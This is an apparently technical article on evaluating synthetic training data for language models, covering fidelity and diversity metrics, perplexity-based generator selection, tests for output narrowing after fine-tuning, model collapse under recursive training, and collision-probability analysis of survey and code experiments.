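The finding that generated data never matched real data also depends on how Zhu and colleagues scored the models. They measured loss on the exact words people wrote, so a model can score worse for a good answer in different words.

Suppose that people end a certain story with "She was happy" 80% of the time and "She felt happy" 20% of the time, while a generator has the opposite preference. A model that has learned the generator's proportions has an average loss of

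$$-0.8\log_2 0.2 - 0.2\log_2 0.8 = 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

on the real endings, and a model that has learned people's proportions has a loss of 0.72 bits. A reader would accept every ending from either model, so they would have the same accuracy.

Loss on real text is a good measure when the aim is to write as people do, for example when simulating users. For maths or code, developers usually care more about correct answers, and training on generated data can produce more of them than training on human-written data. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters answered more GSM8K test questions correctly after training on a fully generated version of the training set than after training on the original. Zhu and colleagues used different tasks and a different generator, so the choice of measure may not fully explain why their results differ.

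### Measuring fidelity and diversity separately

The same paper offers a way to tell whether a generated dataset is too narrow or too unlike the task by comparing it with a reference dataset. The fidelity score measures how close the generated texts are to the reference, and the diversity score measures how evenly they cover it.

For two sets of equal size, the calculation works like this:

1. Embed every text in both sets.
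2. For each generated text, find the distance to the nearest reference text. The average is $c_{\text{near}}$. Several generated texts may share the same nearest neighbour.
3. Pair the generated texts with the reference texts one to one, so that each reference text has exactly one partner, and choose the pairing with the smallest average distance. That average is $c_{\text{pair}}$, the optimal transport cost.
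4. Compute the average distance $\kappa$ between two random reference texts, which sets the scale.

The scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = \exp\left(-\frac{c_{\text{near}}}{\kappa}\right), \qquad \text{diversity} = \exp\left(-\frac{c_{\text{pair}} - c_{\text{near}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

Both have a maximum of 1. Suppose that half the reference problems are about percentages and half are about speeds, with a distance of 1 between problems of different kinds and 0 between problems of the same kind, so $\kappa = 0.5$. The table compares three generated sets.

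| Generated set | $c_{\text{near}}$ | $c_{\text{pair}}$ | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, each 0.1 from the real ones | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Percentages only, 0.1 from the real ones | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Both kinds, each 0.5 from the real ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

In the second set, half the percentage problems have to pair with speed problems at a distance of 1, which raises $c_{\text{pair}}$ and lowers diversity. The third set covers both kinds but doesn't resemble the reference. Unlike the Vendi score, this diversity score doesn't rise when a dataset includes topics outside the reference. Stories about demon kings would lower the fidelity of a dataset meant to resemble everyday stories.

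The researchers first tested the scores on academic papers and Wikipedia articles with known topics. They built ten collections of ten topics each. As they included more of a collection's topics in the evaluated set, diversity rose clearly in all ten, while fidelity stayed roughly level in most. When they replaced the reference topics one at a time with unrelated ones, fidelity fell, but only by about 0.01 per topic. A small difference in fidelity can therefore reflect a substantial change in content.

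They then applied the scores to generated maths problems. GPT-4.1 rewrote problems from the GSM8K training set, which contains about 7,400 problems. The narrowest of the seven datasets used the first 0.1% of these, about seven problems, as seeds, and GPT-4.1 wrote 999 variants of each. The broadest used the first 10%, with nine variants of each. All seven datasets were about the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions, and GPT-5.4 adjusted the numbers in any problem whose answer wasn't a positive whole number.

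The researchers used a generated reference, with one new problem for each of the 7,400 original GSM8K problems. This was the same fully generated dataset that beat the original training set. If they had used the original problems as the reference, a low score could have reflected the difference in style between GPT-4.1 and the people who wrote GSM8K, instead of a lack of different problems.

Fidelity was similar across the seven datasets, and diversity rose with the number of seeds. The accuracy of the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model correlated with diversity at 0.973. Its correlation with fidelity was −0.670, which was not statistically significant.

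The result for diversity is strong, but it comes from only seven datasets, and ranking them by number of seeds alone would have given the same order. The result for fidelity doesn't show that resemblance is unimportant, because the researchers designed the datasets to have similar fidelity. The datasets also included their seed problems, so the broader ones had more human-written questions. Those questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, since the fully generated dataset had none and still did better than the original.

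The strong result for diversity is compatible with Jung and colleagues' finding that gains on GSM8K faded once diversity passed a moderate level, because datasets built from seven or fifteen problems are much narrower than most developers would use.

### Fit between the data and the trained model

A dataset can resemble the task and still be hard for a particular model to learn from. One sign is high perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers usually compute perplexity on the responses before fine-tuning. Unusual styles, high temperatures and paraphrasing can all raise perplexity while adding variety.

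*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) uses perplexity to explain why models often learn better from model-written answers than from human-written ones. Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K problems, reached 43.4% accuracy with human solutions and 59.7% with GPT-4's. The human solutions had higher perplexity. GPT-4's answers also contained more detail, but asking GPT-4 for even more detailed steps usually didn't help.

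To test perplexity more directly, they had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 write answers and then paraphrase them, producing versions with the same meaning but different perplexity. They then trained two models on each version for three tasks. Models trained on the lower-perplexity version did better in all 12 comparisons, though one difference was only 0.1 points. Mistral's accuracy on algebra problems was 30.3% after training on answers with a perplexity of 2.10, and 23.1% after training on answers with a perplexity of 4.66.

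This test is flawed because paraphrasing may have introduced errors or awkward wording into the high-perplexity versions. Those versions were probably paraphrases, since in all six comparisons that used Claude, the results for the low-perplexity version are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for Claude's direct answers. A second experiment avoids this problem by having GPT-4 correct the trained model's own answers with as few changes as possible. After training on the corrected answers, Mistral's accuracy was 31.4% on algebra and 56.2% on GSM8K, close to its accuracy after training on GPT-4's own answers, even though the corrected answers were shorter.

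*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) found a similar pattern. Summaries by Qwen3-14B were better training data than summaries by GPT-5-mini or legal experts, and they also had the lowest perplexity for trained models of all four sizes.

The lowest perplexity is not always best. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) found that low-perplexity examples trained a model better than random or high-perplexity ones. The model's own text had the lowest perplexity of all, but the paper warns that such data lacks diversity and may keep the model from improving beyond its current level.

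Comparisons across generators are especially unreliable. *The Signal is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) divided each generator's maths solutions into thirds by the probability the trained model assigned them. Within a single generator, training on the most likely third always worked best. With solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, average accuracy was 38.2% after training on the most likely third and 32.0% after training on the least likely, compared with 35.3% before training.

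The pattern reversed when Just and colleagues compared three generators. The trained models assigned the highest likelihood to Qwen3-32B's solutions, yet training on those gave the worst results. They argue that models learn reusable steps, while the likelihood of a long solution mostly reflects how well its earlier text predicts what follows. They therefore split each solution into steps and scored the likelihood of each step given only the problem and a few preceding steps. Choosing among three generators' solutions by this score gave a 32-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary likelihood and 65.1% for random choice.

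Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested many more combinations. Eleven generators each solved 5,000 maths problems, and the researchers fine-tuned five models on each generator's solutions. They propose the rank-surprisal ratio:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, 100)}{\sum_k -\ln p_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the trained model gives to token $k$ before fine-tuning, and $r_k$ is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, where 1 is the most likely. The token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of $p_k$. A low ratio means the tokens are somewhat surprising but still rank near the top of the model's list. The idea is that such text gives the model something to learn without being too unfamiliar. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B with six of the generators.

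| Generator | Average surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

Magistral's solutions were the least surprising and gave the second-worst result, while the most surprising solutions gave the worst. Across all five models, the rank correlation with accuracy after training was 0.49 for average surprisal and 0.86 for the ratio. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a more elaborate score based on gradients, which had a correlation of 0.59 in the same comparison.

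The ratio works with little data. Computing it on 200 solutions per generator gave the same correlation as computing it on all 5,000. But it is sensitive to the cap on ranks, and the correlation fell to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. The evidence comes almost entirely from maths, so the ratio needs testing on other tasks before anyone relies on it for them.

*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes less compute. Each candidate generator rephrases the same problems in at most 100 tokens, and the developer computes the trained model's average loss on the rephrased problems. In the paper's maths experiment, generators with a higher rephrasing loss led to worse models after training. Low loss is less ambiguous here than on full solutions, because a rephrased problem contains little reasoning for the model to learn. Jin and colleagues use this loss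 to choose a generator, but they warn against choosing problems the same way. For that, they use a related score to discard the problems with the lowest loss, since these tend to be easy.

### A check to run before training

A developer can combine these methods on a few hundred examples, before paying for the full dataset:

1. Collect about 400 real examples of the task that the generator hasn't seen, and split them at random into two halves, A and B. Generate 200 examples with the planned settings.
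2. Compare the generated examples with the real ones on simple properties such as length, format and the share of each type of request. In the ROCStories experiment, a comparison of lengths was enough to reveal a difference.
3. Compute fidelity and diversity for the generated examples with A as the reference, separately for prompts and responses. Then compute the same scores for B. Even two samples of real data don't score exactly 1, so B shows what a good score looks like for this task and embedding model.
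4. If fidelity is well below B's, read the generated examples that lie furthest from any real one. If the topics are wrong, change the request. If only the style differs, decide whether style matters for the task. The developer can remove most of its effect by having the generator write one new example from each example in A and using those as the reference.
5. If diversity is well below B's, look for real examples with no generated example nearby, and add seeds or attributes that cover them.
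6. Have each candidate generator answer the same 200 prompts, check the answers, and compute their average surprisal and rank-surprisal ratio under the model to be trained. Drop a generator whose surprisal is far above the others', but don't choose one just because its surprisal is lowest. For reasoning tasks, prefer a low ratio.

These scores come without thresholds that apply to every task. If two candidate datasets have similar scores, a developer can fine-tune a small model on a sample of each and compare the two models on the task's own metric.

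## Measuring whether the trained model's outputs have narrowed

Checks on a dataset can't show how varied the trained model's writing will be, so a developer also has to sample from the model after training. A low diversity score alone doesn't show that fine-tuning narrowed the outputs, because the prompts may leave little room for variety, the sampling settings may suppress it, or the model may have been just as repetitive before. The developer has to run the same test on several sources of text to find out whether fine-tuning narrowed the outputs and whether the generated data was the cause.

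### Setting up the test

The test should include both open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, and constrained ones, such as sentences to translate. Guo, Shang and Clavel used five tasks, ordered by how much creativity each allows: continuing a Wikipedia passage, translating, summarising news, continuing a conversation and continuing a story. Narrower outputs mean fewer ideas on open-ended prompts but may only mean fewer mistakes on constrained ones, so an average over both could mix a loss with an improvement.

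A developer could run the test like this:

1. Choose about 200 open-ended and 200 constrained prompts that resemble real use and don't appear in the training set. Use the same prompts for every model.
2. Draw 16 responses to each prompt. Do this once at temperature 1 with no cutoff on unlikely tokens, which shows the distribution the model has learned, and once with the settings that users will get.
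3. Let the responses end naturally and record their lengths. Then cut them to a common length before computing any measure that depends on length.
4. Check the quality of the responses, since garbled text can raise diversity scores, and report the share that is unusable. Compute diversity on equal numbers of usable responses.
5. Compute per-prompt diversity from each group of 16, and pooled diversity from one response per prompt. Use at least one lexical, one syntactic and one semantic measure.
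6. Compare the models prompt by prompt. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.15 across 200 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.01.

The temperature should be the same for every model, even if one looks much more repetitive. Fine-tuning can concentrate a model's probabilities, and raising the temperature to compensate would hide the effect the test is meant to detect.

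Length matters most when model outputs are compared with human writing. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had 12 LLMs answer a set of general questions, and the answers were on average three times as long as the human-written ones.

### What each comparison isolates

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before this round of fine-tuning measures the whole effect of fine-tuning. This includes changes that any dataset for the task would have caused, such as learning to keep to one format. If the earlier model is a base model, it may also go off topic, and a diversity measure will count this as variety. Adding a few example responses to the base model's prompt makes the comparison fairer.

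Human responses show how much variety the task allows. A gap between the trained model and people partly reflects the model's limited ability and the sampling settings, so it doesn't show that the training data is at fault. Most datasets have only one human response per prompt, so this comparison usually covers only diversity pooled across prompts.

The developer can separate the effect of generated text from the effect of fine-tuning by training a second copy of the starting model on human-written responses to the same prompts, for the same number of steps. Any difference between the two fine-tuned models then comes from the source of the responses or from chance. If people have answered only 1,000 of the prompts, the developer can train both copies on those 1,000.

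### Six generations of fine-tuning

Early work by Guo and colleagues includes a copy of this kind, although they designed the experiment to study recursive training (training each new model on text written by the one before it). They used OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on three tasks that gave it increasing freedom. It summarised news articles in about 28 tokens, completed the abstracts of scientific papers from the title and first sentence, and wrote stories from short prompts.

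Model 1 was fine-tuned on human-written text. It then responded to all the training prompts, and its responses became the training data for Model 2. The process continued up to Model 6. Every generation started from a fresh copy of OPT-350M, so a decline could pass from one generation to the next only through the data.

For lexical diversity, they cut the outputs to fixed lengths and computed distinct-3, among other measures. For syntactic diversity, they turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations and averaged the distance between trees. For semantic diversity, they averaged the distance between pairs of sentence embeddings. The table gives the scores as percentages.

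| Task and measure | Human text | Model 1 (trained on human text) | Model 2 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, distinct-3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| News, syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 0.82 |
| News, semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts, distinct-3 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts, syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts, semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 37.1 |
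| Stories, distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 38.6 |
| Stories, syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 3.41 | 1.96 |
| Stories, semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 42.5 |

For stories, distinct-3 was 32 points lower in Model 6's outputs than in human text. It was already 26.4 points lower in the outputs of Model 1, which was fine-tuned without generated text. A small model and a sampling temperature of 0.7 are likely reasons for this initial gap. The five rounds of training on generated text lowered distinct-3 by only another 5.6 points. Someone who compared Model 6 only with human text would therefore attribute too much of the loss to the generated data.

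Syntactic diversity in stories shows the opposite pattern: it fell only from 4.84 to 4.23 between human text and Model 1, then dropped to 1.96 by Model 6. Most of the decline came from training on generated data, and a test that counted only words and phrases would have missed it.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declines fastest in the most creative tasks. This holds narrowly for syntactic diversity, which fell by 54% for stories and 50% for news from Model 1 to Model 6, and rose by 8% for abstracts. It doesn't hold for distinct-3, which fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news and 39% for abstracts over the same span.

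The tasks are also hard to compare because they used different sampling settings. Stories used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together have a probability of 90%. News used a temperature of 0.3 and p = 0.1, which usually leaves only the most likely token to choose from. If the training responses for news were generated with the same settings, each model was trained on little more than the one summary of each article that the previous model was most likely to produce. This may be why news lost more lexical diversity than stories did.

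Semantic diversity barely changed in any task, but this is weak evidence that the range of meanings survived, because mean pairwise distance is insensitive when diversity is high. Guo and colleagues also noticed that successive sentences became less coherent, which may have kept the measured diversity high, since unrelated sentences lie far apart in embedding space. One of their examples shows narrowing that is obvious to a reader. Human abstracts in their dataset often link to the paper's code, and after a few generations the model filled its abstracts with one invented link after another.

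They tested two remedies on stories. First, they used a classifier to score each generated story for acceptable language and discarded the worst 20% before training. This made the decline in diversity considerably steeper, probably because such a filter favours ordinary phrasing. Second, they added human-written stories that no earlier model had seen, about one for every four generated ones, which slowed the decline only slightly.

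All these scores are pooled, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would generate the same story every time from the same prompt.

### When correctness rises and diversity falls

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model whose outputs have narrowed has become worse or just more reliable. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, avoided this problem by using logic expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can evaluate. They trained a model with about 10.6 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 expressions that all evaluate to True. The model then generated 10,000 expressions, which went into the training data for the next model, and they repeated this process for 50 generations.

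About 20% of the first model's expressions were not true. When each model learned only from its predecessor's output, that share fell to zero by the sixth generation. Diversity, measured by the number of token changes needed to turn one expression into another, fell at the same time. By generation 39, the model wrote the same expression every time.

The models converged on whatever most of their training data had in common, which in the main experiment was that the expressions were True. When Briesch and colleagues started instead with expressions that were all False, later models came to write only False ones. The main experiment therefore doesn't show that the models learned logic at the expense of variety.

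The sampling temperature of 0.8 probably contributed to this. Suppose that each model learns its predecessor's outputs perfectly, and that every round samples at temperature $T$. After $k$ rounds, the probability of a token $v$ at a given point in the text is

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)^{(1/T)^k}$$

At temperature 1, the exponent stays at 1 and the probabilities don't change. At 0.8, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% shift to 85% and 15% after one round, and to 99.5% and 0.5% after six. More data wouldn't prevent this, since the calculation already assumes perfect learning.

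A developer who checks only for exact duplicates would notice narrowing late. The number of different outputs stayed steady for about ten generations while the expressions became more alike, then fell to around 400 by generation 15 and fewer than ten by generation 21.

Briesch and colleagues also varied how they built each new training set.

| How they built each new training set | Loss of diversity after 50 generations |
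|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100% |
| Fixed size, with the latest output replacing 10% of the set each time | 68% |
| Fixed size, in equal parts from the original data and every model so far | 30% |
| Growing, with no new real data | about 36% |
| Growing, with 10% of each addition real | 22% |
| Growing, with 25% of each addition real | about 11% |

Most of these figures come from a single run. The sets with losses of 30% and 36% differ only in size, with the same mixture of original and generated data in every generation, so a six-point gap between settings may mean little. The larger differences are more convincing. Keeping old data greatly reduced the loss, and adding new real data reduced it further, but diversity fell in every condition.

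### Replacing data or accumulating it

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse, but they define the term differently. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern the model's loss on real test data, and others concern a decline in variety.

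Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over generations: finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution exactly, and imperfect training. Finite samples alone can eliminate rare events. If 1 response in 10,000 is of some rare kind, a sample of 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that reproduced that sample's proportions exactly would never produce that kind of response, and if its outputs replaced the old data, no later model could recover it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time before a model stops producing a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

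In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M on Wikipedia text and used each model to generate the training data for the next. The outputs became more probable under the first model, but a few were so odd that the first model would never have produced them. The researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so this removed variety in every round. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance on real text declined only slightly, but they also trained for twice as many passes through the data in that condition.

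In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if each model's output replaces the earlier data or is added to it. They pretrained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was LLM-generated. The table shows the loss of the fourth model in a series of 9-million-parameter models. The first model's loss was 1.82.

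| Training data for the fourth model | Sampling at temperature 1 | Sampling at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Replaced by a larger generated set each time | 2.18 | not tested |
| Replaced by a generated set of the same size | 2.39 | 5.82 |

Accumulating data kept the loss from rising. Dataset size explains only part of this advantage, since a generated dataset of equal size still gave a higher loss. The low temperature did great harm when data was replaced but almost none when it was accumulated. The slight improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 may come from longer training, because one pass through a larger dataset takes more steps.

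Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a series of linear regressions, each fitted to noisy outputs of the earlier ones. If $c$ is the first model's expected error on test data, the $n$-th model's error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

When each generation's data replaces the earlier data, its noise adds to all the noise from previous generations. If the data accumulates instead, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise changes the fitted model by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is ten times the first model's under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation, where it can never exceed 1.65 times.

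These results concern test loss, which can change for reasons unrelated to diversity. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues examine a proof that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous one makes the curve infinitely narrow and its distance from the original grow without limit. The distance grows because the curve's average drifts away, while the narrowing contributes only a limited amount.

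Accumulating data can also keep the loss under control while variety declines. In another experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses mostly disappeared. Briesch and colleagues' growing datasets also lost diversity.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found the same in larger language models. They ran chains of 20 generations with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using a growing pool of data that received some new human text each time. For one set of tweets, semantic diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of each addition was generated. It fell further as the generated share rose to a half, then stayed about the same at higher shares. The size of the loss varied between datasets. They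 divided the final score by the score of the first model, which was trained only on human text, so their figures separate the effect of repeated training from that of a single round of fine-tuning.

They also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together. Properties of the human text in one domain rarely predicted losses in another (only 3 of 21 significant relationships crossed domains), so a developer whose model writes several kinds of text should test each kind separately.

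Theorists still disagree about how well accumulation works. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that every model in a chain can stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. The proof requires certain technical conditions and enough samples per generation, though the number needed grows very slowly with the length of the chain. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also says that accumulation avoids collapse only under such conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse.

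Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image experiment in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had levelled off.

### How much recursive results say about one round

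Most developers fine-tune a model once on a generated dataset, which corresponds to the step from Model 1 to Model 2 in Guo and colleagues' chain. In that step, distinct-3 fell by 1.1 points for stories, 4.4 for news and 8.5 for abstracts. Syntactic diversity fell from 4.23 to 3.41 for stories but rose slightly for the other two tasks. One round had a much smaller effect than five, though for abstracts it accounted for nearly half of the total fall in distinct-3. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the smallest of these changes may be due to chance.

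The finite size of the training sample can't cause much narrowing in a single round. If a model exactly reproduced the proportions in a random sample of $M$ responses, the expected chance that two of its responses differ would be $1 - 1/M$ times what it was before. With 10,000 responses, that is a loss of 0.01%. Rare kinds of response may disappear, but the overall diversity score would barely change. A clear drop after one round therefore probably has another cause, such as a low sampling temperature, a filter or a repetitive generator.

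A single round of training on synthetic data could narrow a model's outputs more in practice than in these chains, mainly because of the generator. Guo and colleagues generated their first synthetic dataset with a model that had just been trained on human text for the same task. Developers usually use an instruction-tuned generator, whose outputs are often already repetitive, so the model they train learns from a narrow distribution even in the first round.

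Schaffelder and Gatt tested a single round of training on more recent models and compared the results with both the untrained model and a copy trained on human answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 13,500 questions, once with human answers and once with the model's own. They then measured the perplexity of the outputs under the untrained model, where lower means more predictable. The average was 1.30 for the untrained model's outputs, 1.26 after training on its own answers, 1.38 after training on answers from several generators, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Training on its own answers therefore made the model's outputs only slightly more predictable than before, but they were far more predictable than those of the copy trained on human answers.

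Perplexity of this kind measures diversity only indirectly, because it also rises when the text is merely unfamiliar. When Schaffelder and Gatt trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama on answers from the 8-billion-parameter one, perplexity rose from 1.20 to 1.27, although answers from small generators were no more varied than those from larger ones. Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the rise after training on human answers. Sampling sixteen responses to each of a few hundred prompts would measure the variety of each model's outputs more directly.

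Results on recursive training matter more to a developer who regularly generates new data with the latest version of a model and trains the next version on it. On this evidence, the safest approach is to keep the original human data and all earlier datasets, add new human text when possible, and sample at temperature 1. Starting each version from the same base model also makes the cause of any decline easier to trace, because only the data can pass a problem from one version to the next. A model that continues from its predecessor's weights also inherits the effects of all earlier training. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes between these two setups in its experiments.

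Choosing what to generate can also help. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes five rounds of instruction tuning with a fixed budget for labelled examples. When instructions were generated without selection, the models performed worse than they did with human data. Selecting instructions by how uncertain the model was about its answers improved performance slightly but steadily. Performance can improve while outputs narrow, as in the experiment with logic expressions, so the developer should run the same diversity test, with the same prompts and settings, on every version of the model.

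## Checking whether variety in the training set carries over to the outputs

After SFT on a limited dataset, a model can be less or more varied than its target distribution. Skobelev and colleagues analyse both errors using collision probability, which is the chance that two responses to the same prompt match, and the collision ratio. The ratio is above 1 when the model is less varied than its target.

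### Why a model can miss its target in either direction

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model many times, each time on a new sample from the same target distribution. The runs will differ a little. For one prompt, let $p$ be the target distribution and $q$ the distribution that a single run learns. The bias $b$ is the average of $q$ over all runs, minus $p$. The expected collision gap is then

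$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \underbrace{\sum_y \mathrm{Var}(q(y))}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sum_y b(y)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\sum_y p(y)\,b(y)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The formula holds because collision probability is a sum of squares, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Variance and squared bias can't be negative, so they can only make outputs narrower. The alignment term is positive when the average run gives too much probability to responses that are common in the target, and negative when it gives too much to rare ones.

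If people answer a question "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, the collision probability is 0.58. The table compares two possible averages for this question, assuming the probability of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs.

| | Average run says "yes" 80% of the time | Average run says "yes" 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Squared bias | 0.02 | 0.02 |
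| Alignment | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Expected gap | +0.12 (too narrow) | −0.04 (too varied) |

Variance makes outputs too narrow even when the runs are right on average. If three answers are equally common and the training set has six responses to the prompt, four of them might happen to be the same. Which answer the sample favours is a matter of chance, but any uneven sample has a higher collision probability than the target. If a model simply reproduced the proportions among its $n$ training responses to a prompt, its expected collision ratio would be

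$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{N_2(p) - 1}{n}$$

where $N_2(p)$ is the target's effective number of responses. With four effective responses, the ratio is 4 for one training response per prompt, 1.75 for four and 1.1 for thirty. The size of the whole dataset doesn't appear in the formula. Real models can do better than this because they also learn from similar prompts.

Skobelev and colleagues measured the three terms by training 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. Models that started from random weights were too varied after training on the smallest samples and too narrow at most larger sizes. In the second language, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. After 500 training examples, their average collision ratio was about 4.5, and nearly all of the excess came from variance. The alignment term was negative at that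 size, and where it was positive, it explained at most 31% of the gap.

### How large the gap can be

The same paper proves that a model with low enough loss can't be far from its target in collision probability:

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The KL divergence is in nats (natural logarithms). If it is 0.04 nats, the model's collision probability differs from the target's by at most 0.2. For a target with a collision probability of 0.34, this bound allows the model's to be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.54, which corresponds to a collision ratio between 0.41 and 1.59.

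The proof starts from the fact that collision probability is the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between pairs of responses. Two such averages can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. This divergence is twice the divergence between the distributions of single responses, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-response divergence.

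The bound is of little use for long responses. The divergence adds up over tokens, so an excess loss of just 0.01 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 100 tokens. The bound is then 1, but the gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1 anyway. Open-ended prompts are also a problem, because two full-length stories almost never coincide. If the target's collision probability is 0.001, a gap of 0.2 would mean a collision ratio of about 200.

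### Survey answers and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four LLMs with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three opinion surveys, including the US General Social Survey. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and asked a question with lettered options. Each training response was one real respondent's answer. For each demographic group with at least 60 respondents, they compared the model's probabilities for the options with the answers of everyone in the group.

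In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the same four models on Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They drew 32 programs per problem from each model and compared the programs' structure. The table shows median collision ratios.

| Model | General Social Survey, before | Highest after any amount of training | After 4.7 million answers | Programs, before | Programs, after |
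|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Before training, three of the four models gave too narrow a range of answers on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, began close to the target, became far too narrow after training on small samples, and recovered with larger ones. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, every model was within 10% of the target on all three surveys. On the General Social Survey, 3,000 examples is about eight answers per question and fewer than one for each combination of question and group, so the models must have learned each group's spread of answers partly from other groups.

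A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model has learned the right answers. A model that says "yes" 30% of the time has the same collision probability as people who say it 70% of the time. Raising the temperature can also bring the ratio to 1 without changing the order of the answers from most to least likely. In the survey experiment, the model's distributions did move closer to people's. The median total variation distance fell from 0.32–0.76, depending on the model and survey, to 0.06–0.11. The result also held for respondents whose answers were not in the training data, with median ratios of 1.01 to 1.05. But the test questions were the same as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the spread of answers carries over to new questions.

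The results for programs are less certain because the researchers could compare only outputs that were valid Python. Before training, 43% of Qwen3.5 2B's outputs and 14% of Qwen3.5 4B's were valid. The 4B model also ran in a mode that writes out its reasoning first, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Its apparent excess of variety before training therefore comes from an unusual minority of its outputs.

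### What a generated target implies

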